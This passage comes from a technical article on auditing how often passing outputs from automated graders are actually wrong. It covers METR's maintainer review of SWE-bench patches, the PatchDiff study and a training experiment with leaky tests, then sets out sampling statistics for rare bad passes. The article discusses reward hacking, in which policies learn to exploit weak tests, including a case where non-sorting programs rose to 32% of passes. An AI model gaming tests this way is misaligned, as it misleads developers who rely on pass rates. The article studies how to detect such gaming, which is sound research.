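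The 19.8% is an average over the raters. Counting only the solutions where both raters found an error gives 7.9%, and counting every solution where at least one did gives 31.7%. The raters agreed on only about a quarter of the solutions that either of them flagged, so the bad share could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%, depending on how the disagreements are resolved. Uesato and colleagues reviewed the disagreements themselves for a separate set of 162 solutions, which they used to validate their reward models. The 200 solutions came from finished models answering test problems, not from training, and the model trained on final answers chose each answer by majority vote among 96 attempts.

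Some of the labeled outputs should be ones the gate rejected, because an audit of passes alone can't give the miss rate. Including them also helps with blinding, since auditors can't assume that every output they see has passed.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) audits programs, written by a stronger model, that check the mathematical counterexamples other models learn to produce. The researchers first tried writing unit tests for these programs but gave up because judging the source code was slow and largely subjective. Instead, one researcher with graduate training in the relevant mathematics judged 177 of the trained models' outputs on held-out problems, of which the programs had accepted 101 and rejected 76. The researchers traced no error to a faulty checking program. An outside judge would have made this more convincing, since the researcher had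 a stake in the answer.

Auditing only rejections does not measure what share of passes are bad. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study that audited only fail verdicts. The study sampled 150 of them from five benchmarks for agents that operate computers and found that 15.3% were wrong.

### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, an AI system reads a description and writes a patch, a set of changes to the project's code, and an automated grader runs tests on it. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published an audit of patches that the grader accepts. The auditors were four active maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These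 three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the grader and 31 had failed. Of the passing patches, 30 were by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 by Claude Opus 4, 61 by GPT-5 and 63 by Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had the maintainers review every passing patch from these projects except a few corrupted files. It removed leftover debugging files and did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from, though it concedes that they could sometimes have guessed. Because the maintainers saw different models' solutions to the same problem, METR split the reviews into waves with at most one patch per problem. It found no sign that the maintainers grew harsher or more lenient from one wave to the next.

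The known-good items were 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but on average rated them 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections concerned finishing touches.

METR counted every patch that failed the grader as one the maintainers would reject. On that basis, the grader accepted about 56% of the models' attempts and the maintainers about 21%, a gap of 34.9 points. The maintainers therefore rejected roughly 62.5% of the passing patches. METR then divided the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points, and concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

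Dividing by 0.68 assumes that a maintainer accepts a good AI patch as often as a known-good human one, 68% of the time, and never accepts a bad patch. Let g be the share of passes that are good and f the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad patch. Maintainers then accept a share 0.68g + f(1 − g) of passes, which must equal 0.375. The table gives the bad share, 1 − g, under this assumption and three others.

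| Chance of accepting a good AI patch | Chance of accepting a bad AI patch | Implied bad share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 62.5% |
| 68% | 0% | 45% |
| 68% | 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |

The last row would apply if the maintainers recognized AI-written code and held it to a higher standard. The division also assumes that all the rejected human patches were good. Some may have flaws that the original reviewers missed, or may fall short of standards that the project has since raised. The 68% is rough because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty.

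All four figures count a patch as bad if a maintainer would send it back for any reason. The maintainers also recorded whether they rejected each patch because it didn't fix the problem or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. If "bad" means that the program does the wrong thing, rejections for quality alone should not count, and the bad share is lower than 62.5%. Dividing by 0.68 would then be the wrong adjustment, because that figure also reflects rejections of human patches for style. The developer would instead need to know how often maintainers wrongly find functional faults in known-good patches, which is at most how often they reject those patches for any reason.

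The reasons maintainers rejected passing outputs varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults among its passes. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that many attempts that would have failed the grader passed it and fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models. A developer who tracks only total rejections could miss a shift from functional faults to poor code quality.

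METR checked 31 patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 problems, and found one problem where the grader had rejected a valid patch. The patches came from a pilot and a later check and weren't randomly sampled, so 1 in 27 is a weak estimate of how often the grader wrongly rejects patches. The gap between the grader and the maintainers varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so it's unclear whether pytest's tests are weaker or its reviewer is stricter.

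METR audited a benchmark, not a training run. The patches came from finished models that had one attempt at each problem and weren't rewarded for passing these tests. If a training run used such tests to check outputs, the policy would adapt to them, so the 45% can't serve as an estimate of the share of passes that are bad in that run. The same method would work there if the patches came from the training log.

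### Flagging patches by machine and inspecting some by hand

A year earlier, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) audited patches from the same benchmark in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, counting a patch as bad only if it was certainly incorrect. They studied 877 patches from three systems (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) that had passed the grader. The grader runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test.

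The tool PatchDiff compares each patch with the developers' fix to find faults that the projects' own tests miss. It identifies functions that the two patches affect and gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code. The model writes tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if it passes every time with one and fails at least once with the other. It flagged 260 patches, or 29.6%, as behaving differently from the developers' fix.

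A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the first author inspected 77 of the flagged patches, about 30%, and discussed unclear cases with a colleague. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the problem description didn't specify what the program should do. Half of the incorrect patches broke something that had worked before. In one case, a geometry library reported an error about imaginary coordinates when there weren't any. The patch turned off the check in the mode where the error occurred, so the library would then accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

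Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the 77 inspected patches to all 877. If 22 of those 77 are wrong, about 74 of the 260 flagged patches are. Adding 23 patches that the projects' tests had caught but PatchDiff had not flagged gives about 97, and they report an estimate of 11.0%. They state that this assumes incorrect patches are spread evenly among the flagged ones, so the 77 are typical of the other 183. We can partly check this from their counts. The projects' tests had caught 14.3% of the 77 inspected patches and 17.3% of all 260, so on that measure the inspected patches resemble the rest.

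The 11.0% estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, for two reasons. It counts none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were, the same calculation would give 31%. It also assumes that all 594 patches that neither PatchDiff nor the projects' tests had caught were correct, although PatchDiff used a small language model and tested at most ten functions per patch. Labeling a random sample of those 594 would have shown roughly how many errors PatchDiff missed.

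This figure and METR's 45% come from the same benchmark, but from different AI systems and partly different projects. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study defined a bad patch. Maintainers reject patches for poor quality, which Wang and colleagues did not count as bad. Maintainers also know their project's requirements, so they can judge cases that an outsider has to leave undecided.

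### An audit of a whole training run

The audit by Zhang covers outputs that a policy produced during training, and the way Zhang arrived at the figure of 47.57% is instructive.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, under two conditions that differed only in the tests a program had to pass to earn reward. The leaky arm used the few original tests for each task, and the hardened arm used the much larger set of extra tests instead. Both arms used GRPO for 400 steps on the same 250 basic Python tasks, with the same five random seeds. The leaky arm collected 8.37 points more reward, but this reflected its weaker tests and not greater ability. On held-out tasks, the model from the hardened arm was only 0.20 points better, and the upper confidence limit of 0.75 was inside the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set beforehand.

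In the leaky arm, 2,821 programs earned reward but failed the extra tests. These suspects made up about 15% of the arm's rewarded programs. Some of the extra tests are wrong, so they are not gold labels. One task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters, and the expected answers in its extra tests came from a reference solution with a bug. For the string "Aaa", the expected answer is 0 when the right answer is 1. The bug makes a correct program fail 48 of the 102 tests. Other tests use inputs that the task rules out, or follow a convention that the task description never mentions. Some correct programs also fail because they are too slow for the time limit.

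Zhang first tried to audit a sample. In a blind check of 24 suspects, 8 of the verdicts depended on defects in the tests, and Zhang threw the result out. In a second check, 6 of 20 programs labeled as wrong were not clearly wrong, which was too many for the labels to pass. This check had only about a 1% chance of succeeding by the plan's own numbers, which Zhang reports as a design error. Both samples also came from a pool that was chosen for its many suspects and covered only five distinct tasks. Zhang then decided to audit all 2,821 suspects under written rules, and to require any future check to have at least an 80% chance of succeeding if the labels are right.

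The rules went through several versions, and the share of suspects confirmed as wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% (1,342 programs). Each new rule could only excuse programs that earlier versions had counted as wrong. This protects against exaggerating the problem, but if a rule excused a program that was wrong, later rules couldn't put it back. The rules came after Zhang had seen some of the programs, and Zhang classes the result as exploratory. Zhang decided every case, so the study doesn't measure how often a second person would have disagreed.

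The 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5% shows how much the figure might change with a different set of tasks. It doesn't reflect luck in choosing which suspects to label, since Zhang labeled them all. Zhang calculated the interval by resampling whole tasks, because suspects from the same task tend to be wrong together or excusable together. In one task, Zhang excused all 97 suspects because the extra tests gave decimal numbers to a function meant for whole numbers. Tasks like this lower the average over programs but count only once in the average over tasks. That is why the average over tasks is much higher, at 80.8%.

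Multiplying 15% by 47.57% gives the share of rewarded programs confirmed to be bad, about 7%. The true figure is probably higher, because Zhang never examined wrong programs that passed both the original and the extra tests. A random sample from all the passes would have included such programs.

The share of suspects barely changed during training, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last, and the trend was compatible with zero. The confirmed share of suspects was 49.1% in the first half and 46.0% in the second. Zhang then ran two other model families for 800 steps and again found no growth, though for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a rise of about four points. The untrained models were already making the same errors. Of the 11 most persistent kinds of wrong output, 9 appeared at least as often among the untrained models' suspects as among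 the trained models'.

This stability explains why a small audit before training worked well. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, recorded the fraction that failed the extra ones. Ranking the tasks by this fraction gave a similar order to ranking them by their share of suspects during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean identical orders). On the 77 tasks that Zhang marked as leaky from the audit, 45.9% of rewarded programs were suspects, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

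The audit before training predicted which tasks would produce suspects better than it predicted how many each would produce. On one task, only one of the untrained model's 16 programs passed the original tests. That program also passed the extra tests, so the audit recorded no leak, yet suspects later made up more than half of the task's rewarded programs. The audit also predicted suspects, not confirmed errors, and some of the tasks with the most suspects had faulty extra tests.

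These results all come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short Python exercises and at most 800 training steps. Zhang's policies did not learn to exploit the weak tests as the policy in the median example did, but a larger model, a longer run or a harder task would give a policy more opportunity to do so. Zhang cites other work in which reward hacking increased with task length, and does not claim that the flat trend would hold outside the conditions tested.

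## How many passes must be labelled when bad ones are rare?

About 7% of the programs that earned reward in Zhang's leaky arm were confirmed to be wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 200 passes contains about 14 bad ones, enough for a usable estimate. A better gate makes bad passes rarer, so the audit needs a larger sample. If only one pass in 1,000 is bad, 82% of samples of 200 contain no bad passes.

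A bad share that small can still matter. If 0.1% of passes are bad, a run of 10,000 steps with 1,000 passes per step rewards 10,000 bad outputs as if they were good. Training can also make a rare error common. In the median example, programs that don't sort made up 0.66% of passes before training and 32% afterward, and a sample of 300 passes from the untrained policy would have had a 14% chance of including none of them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about deployment, where large-scale use can make a low-probability event an eventual certainty.

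### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the developer draws n passes at random, each with the same chance of selection, and auditors label them without error. If the bad share is q, each label is like the toss of a coin that comes up bad with probability q. The chance that all n labels are good is (1 − q)^n. For a bad share of 1% and 300 labels, that is 4.9%, so a clean sample of 300 would be surprising if the bad share were 1% or more. By convention, statisticians rule out every rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound, which solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05:

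q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Drug developers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this use as a regulatory requirement.

| Labels, all good | 95% upper bound on the bad share | Chance of a clean sample if the bad share is 0.1% |
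|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

Labelling 300 passes and finding none bad rules out a bad share above about 1% at 95% confidence, but that result is likely whether the true share is 0.1% or zero. Even after 3,000 labels with none bad, ten million passes could still include nearly 10,000 bad outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce the same result 59% of the time.

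A reported bound should come with the convention used to calculate it. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a collection meet a condition, uses a 10% cutoff, which gives a bound of about 2.3/n for a clean sample of n. Statistical software often returns a two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end and gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n. For 300 clean labels, these bounds are 0.8% and 1.2%. *SignalCount* also points out that drawing without replacement, as an audit does, makes a clean sample slightly less likely, so the bound is slightly conservative.

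A developer who insists on a clean sample will often reject an acceptable gate. If the true bad share is 0.5%, a sample of 299 comes up clean only 22% of the time. A larger sample can allow a few bad passes and still support the same claim:

| Bad passes allowed | Labels needed to show a bad share below 1% | Labels needed to show a bad share below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
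| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

With 1,049 labels and up to five bad passes allowed, the gate whose passes are 0.5% bad meets the 1% standard 57% of the time. The developer has to choose the number of labels and the number of bad passes allowed before labeling, because extending the sample whenever a bad pass turns up gives the gate extra chances to succeed.

### An interval around a handful of bad passes

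If auditors find two bad passes among 200, the estimated rate is 1%. The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the coin-toss model and runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. The upper end is the rate at which a sample of 200 would have a 2.5% chance of containing two or fewer bad passes. The lower end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing two or more. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) explains that intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the rate and the sample size.

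The more familiar formula takes the sample's estimate, q, and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). For two bad passes in 200 it gives −0.4% to 2.4%, but a share can't be negative, and the upper end is a third lower than it should be. If the sample contains no bad passes, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, can also shrink to zero width. If the true bad share is 0.1% and the developer labels 300 passes, 74% of samples contain no bad pass, so the formula's "95%" interval contains the true share only about 26% of the time.

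The formula fails because it treats the number of bad passes as if it followed a symmetric bell curve. When a sample should contain only one or two bad passes, the count can't fall far below that but can rise well above it. Bai and Lam give a limit on the resulting error that depends on the expected number of bad passes, not the number of labels. With two expected, the error in the stated confidence could be as large as 34 percentage points, and with 30 expected it is at most 9. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, conclude that textbook rules, which often recommend the formula once the expected count reaches some minimum, are misleading. Bai and Lam add that such rules are circular, since the expected count depends on the rate the audit is meant to find.

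Statisticians disagree about the best replacement. For small samples, Brown and colleagues prefer either Wilson's interval, which corrects the normal formula, or a Bayesian interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also favor Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval too wide. Both preferred methods worked well in their small-sample simulations, but the simulated models' true accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so few were close to zero, where Wilson's interval has trouble. If the true bad share is 0.05%, for example, a sample of 300 has a 14% chance of containing at least one bad pass, and even one bad pass puts the lower end of Wilson's interval at 0.06%, above the true share. For a clean sample, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.7/n, slightly lower than the 5% standard requires. The exact interval is therefore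 safer for claiming that the bad share is no more than some figure.

### Labels needed for an estimate

Suppose the developer wants to know the bad share to within a quarter of its value, so that an estimate of 1% comes with an interval from about 0.75% to 1.25%. The half-width 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n) must then equal 0.25q. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = (1.96/0.25)² × (1 − q)/q ≈ 61.5 × (1 − q)/q.

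Estimating the bad share to within about 25% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 6,100 labels when the share is 1% and about 61,000 when it is 0.1%. Either sample should contain about 61 bad passes. When bad passes are rare, the half-width of the confidence interval as a fraction of the estimate is roughly 1.96/√k, where k is the number of bad passes found, so good passes add almost nothing to the relative precision.

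| Precision relative to the estimate | Bad passes needed | Labels at a 1% bad share | Labels at a 0.1% bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| ±25% | 61 | 6,100 | 61,000 |
| ±10% | 384 | 38,000 | 384,000 |

The derivation uses the normal approximation, which is reasonably accurate once the sample contains about 60 bad passes. For 61 bad passes in 6,100 labelled passes, the exact interval is 0.77% to 1.28%.

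The calculation needs a value for q, which the developer doesn't have. Instead, the developer can keep labeling until the sample contains a chosen number of bad passes, a method Bai and Lam analyze. Because the last pass labeled is then always bad, the upper end of the exact interval becomes the ordinary upper end for one fewer bad pass and one fewer label. If a developer decided in advance to stop at the second bad pass and reached it at the 200th label, the interval would run from 0.1% to 2.8%. The method also needs a maximum sample size, because finding 61 bad passes would take about 610,000 labels if the bad share were 0.01%.

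### Upper bound or estimate

Showing that the bad share is below 1% takes 299 clean labels, and estimating a share of 1% to within a quarter of its value takes 20 times as many. RAND, a research organization, found a similar gap when it studied how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the cars meet that rate would take 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, according to the RAND figure reported by GlobalSpec, and about 96 deaths would be expected over that distance.

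An upper bound is enough when a decision depends only on the bad share being low, such as whether to continue a run with the same gate. An estimate is necessary when the figure is used in another calculation. For example, if 80% of outputs pass and 7% of passes are bad, 74% of all outputs are good passes, and any error in the 7% affects the 74%. A developer choosing which of several gates to repair first also needs estimates, because upper bounds from small samples depend more on the number of labels than on how well the gates work. A single confirmed bad pass can be enough to decide whether one gate has a flaw worth fixing, since it may show which test is missing.

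Reporting an upper bound as an estimate overstates how common a problem is. Regulators use the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects that doctors first reported after a drug went on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make an effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. A developer who found no bad outputs among 300 labelled passes would make the same mistake by reporting the upper bound of 1% as the bad share.

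### Several labels from the same prompt

Passes for the same prompt tend to be good or bad together, because the same tests check them. Labelling several of them at once also takes less work per pass, since the auditor has to understand the task only once. Suppose the developer draws 375 prompts at random and labels eight passes for each, or 3,000 in total.

Each label is 1 if the pass is bad and 0 if it is good, so its variance is v = q(1 − q), and the sum of m independent labels has variance mv. If any two labels from the same prompt have correlation ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρv, and the variance of the sum becomes mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the proportion of the total variance that lies between groups, here prompts.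 With eight passes per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, so the 3,000 labels are equivalent to about 670 independent ones and the interval is about 2.1 times as wide.

Correlations this large are plausible. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people, measured a within-prompt correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. When all the answers to a prompt get the same verdict, they count as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes. The usual corrections also need enough groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 as the standard minimum. With fewer, the corrected error bars tend to be too narrow.

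If the developer draws the 3,000 passes at random from the whole log, estimating the log's bad share doesn't require the correction, because the labels are effectively independent even when some prompts produce far more bad passes than others. The correction is necessary when the developer samples whole prompts, or wants the result to apply to prompts that were not in the run. Zhang resampled whole tasks to calculate an interval that would apply to new tasks.

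For a clean sample, dividing by the design effect gives only a rough answer. Kaur advises against putting the reduced sample size into the exact formula and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own bad share drawn from a distribution. The results for 3,000 clean labels from 375 prompts are:

| Assumption about the eight passes for each prompt | 95% upper bound on the bad share |
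|---|---|
| Independent | 0.10% |
| Correlation of 0.5, beta-binomial model | 0.29% |
| Correlation of 0.5, 667 labels in the exact formula | 0.45% |
| Always all good or all bad | 0.80% |

A sample with no bad passes can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every label is the same. Without an estimate from an earlier audit, the developer can either use the last row or label one pass from each of many more prompts.

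The developer has to count bad outputs and labels in the same unit. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal. As a rate per prompt, this gives an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so the rate per response is unknown.

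### Bad passes concentrated in a few prompts

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 has a broken test, that every pass for it is bad, and that all other passes are good. If every prompt has the same number of passes, 0.1% of passes are bad. An audit of eight passes from each of 375 randomly chosen prompts has a 69% chance of including no prompt with a broken test, which gives an estimate of zero. If it includes one, all eight passes from that prompt are bad and the estimate is 0.27%, so this audit can never give an estimate close to 0.1%. Labelling one pass from each of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts takes the same number of labels and has only a 5% chance of missing every broken test.

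The bad share can be low over the whole run but high on some prompts. If 3,000 labels are spread evenly over 1,000 prompts, each prompt gets three, and three good labels only show with 95% confidence that the bad share on that prompt is below 63%. If the same prompts come back throughout training, the policy could learn a wrong solution to one of them while the overall bad share stays near 0.1%. Labelling more passes from suspicious prompts can help, provided the developer corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

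### Using what the developer already knows

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the developer believes about the bad share before the audit. The Beta distribution, with parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b), is a convenient choice. If the audit finds k bad passes among n, the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so a and b act like counts of bad and good passes from earlier labels.

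Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, every bad share from 0 to 100% is equally likely before labelling. If 2 of 200 labelled passes are bad, the posterior is Beta(3, 199), so given this prior, the bad share has a 95% chance of being between 0.3% and 3.6%. The 95% for an exact interval is instead how often the method's intervals would contain the true share over many audits.

The choice of prior matters most when the audit finds nothing:

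| Prior | Mean before the audit | 95% upper bound after 300 clean labels | Mean after 30 bad passes in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 50% | 0.64% | 1.02% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 0.99% | 1.03% |
| Beta(2, 38) | 5% | 1.4% | 1.05% |
| Beta(1, 3001) | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.52% |

With 30 bad passes, the first three priors give nearly the same answer. With none, their upper bounds differ by more than a factor of two, because 300 clean labels rule out high rates but do little to distinguish between low ones. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the data determine the result, and they warn that informative priors can introduce bias. But the uniform prior is not neutral about rare failures. After 300 clean labels, it gives a posterior mean of 0.33%, even though the auditors found no bad passes.

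The last row uses the prior that a developer would have after starting from the uniform prior and labeling 3,000 clean passes at an earlier checkpoint. The upper bound was already 0.10% before the new audit, and 300 more clean labels barely change it. If two of the 300 new labels were bad, the updated mean would be 0.09%, compared with 0.99% under the uniform prior. The old labels dominate the estimate because they outnumber the new ones ten to one, although the policy has changed since the auditors made them. If the developer counted each old label as, for example, a tenth of a new one, the upper bound after 300 clean labels would be 0.5%, but the choice of a tenth is a judgment that the developer can't check using the new labels.

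Some developers may also put some prior probability on the gate being perfect for their task, with a bad share of exactly zero. Suppose that probability is one half. If all other bad shares from 0 to 100% are equally likely, 300 clean labels raise the probability of a perfect gate to 99.7%. If the alternatives are instead bad shares between 0 and 1%, the same labels raise it only to 76%. The first figure is higher because a sample of 300 would easily detect almost all the alternatives, so the clean sample mostly rules out bad shares that nobody took seriously.

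Kaur compares just two possible rates instead of spreading probability over many. If the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean labels reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same labels reduce it only to 44%. One bad output among the 520 would be evidence for 0.5% over 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce about five on average.

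## Can labels be aimed at the passes most likely to be bad?

Estimating a bad share of 1% to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,100 labels drawn uniformly, and only about 61 of them go to bad passes. Developers often have clues that are easy to get about where the bad passes are. A program may fail some extra tests, come from a prompt that caused trouble earlier, or get a low mark from a small classifier. Any of these clues can serve as a *risk score*. The developer draws high-scoring passes more often, then weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection to correct for the unequal sampling. The score affects only which passes auditors look at, and the auditors still decide whether each one is bad.

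### Splitting 1,000 labels between two groups

In stratified sampling, the developer sorts the passes into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose a log holds 100,000 passes and the score marks 5,000 of them as risky. If 15% of the risky passes (750) and 0.2% of the other 95,000 (190) are bad, then 940 of the 100,000 passes are bad, or 0.94%. An estimate of that share from a uniform random sample of 1,000 passes has a standard error of √(0.0094 × 0.9906/1,000), or about 0.31 percentage points.

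In a stratified sample, let W be a group's share of all passes, q the fraction of the group's passes that are bad, and n the number of its passes that are labeled. The estimated bad fraction of all passes is the sum over groups of W times the bad fraction in the group's sample. The variance of this estimate is the sum over groups of W²S²/n, where S = √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of a single label in the group.

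Adding one label to a group lowers that group's term in the variance by about W²S²/n². The best split makes this reduction equal across groups, because otherwise moving a label to the group with the larger reduction would lower the total. The reductions are equal when n is proportional to W × S, a rule called Neyman allocation. In the example, W × S is 0.05 × 0.357 = 0.0179 for the risky group and 0.95 × 0.0447 = 0.0424 for the rest, so the risky group should get 0.0179/0.0603 of the 1,000 labels, or 296. The standard error is then the sum of the W × S terms divided by the square root of the total number of labels, which is 0.0603/√1,000, or 0.19 points.

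| Labels on risky passes | Labels on the rest | Standard error (points) | Uniform labels with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample, about 50 | about 950 | 0.31 | 1,000 |
| 296 | 704 | 0.19 | 2,560 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.21 | 2,200 |
| 950 | 50 | 0.60 | 260 |

An equal split is nearly as good as the best one. This is useful because the rule for the best split depends on the bad share of each group, which the developer can only guess or estimate from a few hundred pilot labels. If labels take longer in some groups, the developer should divide each group's W × S by the square root of the time per label.

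Under the best split, each labeled pass from the risky group represents about 17 passes, and each labeled pass from the rest represents 135. If auditors find 44 bad passes among the 296 labeled in the risky group and one among the 704 labeled in the rest, the estimate is 44 × 16.9 + 1 × 135 = 878 bad passes, or 0.88% of all passes.

### Bad passes that look safe

The 190 bad passes outside the risky group are a fifth of all the bad ones, but they account for 70% of the variance at the best split of the labels. A sample of 704 from that group should contain one or two of them, but 24% of the time it contains none. When that happens, the estimated overall bad rate is about 0.75%, and the usual standard error formula adds no uncertainty for the group, as if it were certainly clean. The exact 95% upper bound for a clean sample of 704 is 0.42%, which is consistent with up to about 400 undetected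 bad passes.

Adding labels to the risky group can't fix this. Even if the developer knew that group's bad share exactly and used all 1,000 labels on the rest, the standard error would be 0.13 points, about what five times as many uniform labels would give. A better score would help more. If it moved 171 of the 190 bad passes now outside the risky group into it, without enlarging the group, 1,000 labels would give an estimate about as precise as 8,600 uniform ones.

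If a developer labels only the risky group, the other 95,000 passes can't be selected. The estimate then settles at 0.75% no matter how many labels the auditors add, and they can't tell from those labels how far it is from the true rate. The audits by Zhang and by Wang and colleagues have this weakness because they labeled only flagged outputs.

The last row of the table shows that the sample from the safe-looking group can't be too small either. With 50 labels for 95,000 passes, each label represents 1,900 passes. About 90% of such audits find nothing bad in that group and give an estimate near 0.75%. The other 10% find at least one bad pass, and each one adds 1.9 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.65% or more. The estimates average out to the true rate over many audits, but hardly any single audit comes close to it.

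### A daily estimate at Pinterest

If the score takes many values, the developer can give each pass its own chance of selection instead of using groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, to estimate each day what share of users' views went to content that breaks a given policy.

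Each item gets a sampling weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is the number of views that day, s is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement, and ε is a small positive floor. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and scores affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The floor keeps every item's chance above zero, and an item without a score gets a stand-in such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the sample. The chance p that a single draw picks an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. To sample from a stream of tens of millions of items, the system draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each one, computes −ln(U)/w, and keeps the items with the smallest results. A training job could pick passes for audit in the same way while it writes its log.

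A language model that can read images then labels the sampled items, with Y = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, from a 1943 paper by Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, averages C × Y/p over the draws. Each draw picks a given item with probability p, so that item's expected contribution is p × (C × Y/p) = C × Y, whatever p is. Summed over all items, these contributions give the expected average, which is the total number of violating views. A bad score changes p but not this expectation, so it makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

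Dividing the estimated number of bad passes by an estimate of all passes, made the same way, gives the share of passes that are bad. This ratio can be slightly off in small samples. A developer who knows exactly how many passes are in the log can divide by that number instead.

Dobi and colleagues tested the choice of γ on 300,000 simulated items, with 10,000 labels per estimate and violations in 0.48% of views. With γ = 0, only views determine selection. Raising γ to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, as much as collecting about 3.4 times as many labels would. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few low-scoring items with very large inverse weights dominated every estimate.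 They advise using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

A low *effective sample size* is a warning sign of this kind of collapse. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for it is (Σa)²/Σa², where a is each label's weight in the estimate. This equals the number of labels when all the weights are the same. At γ = 4 it was about 1% of the number of labels, so 10,000 labels were equivalent to about 100 equally weighted ones.

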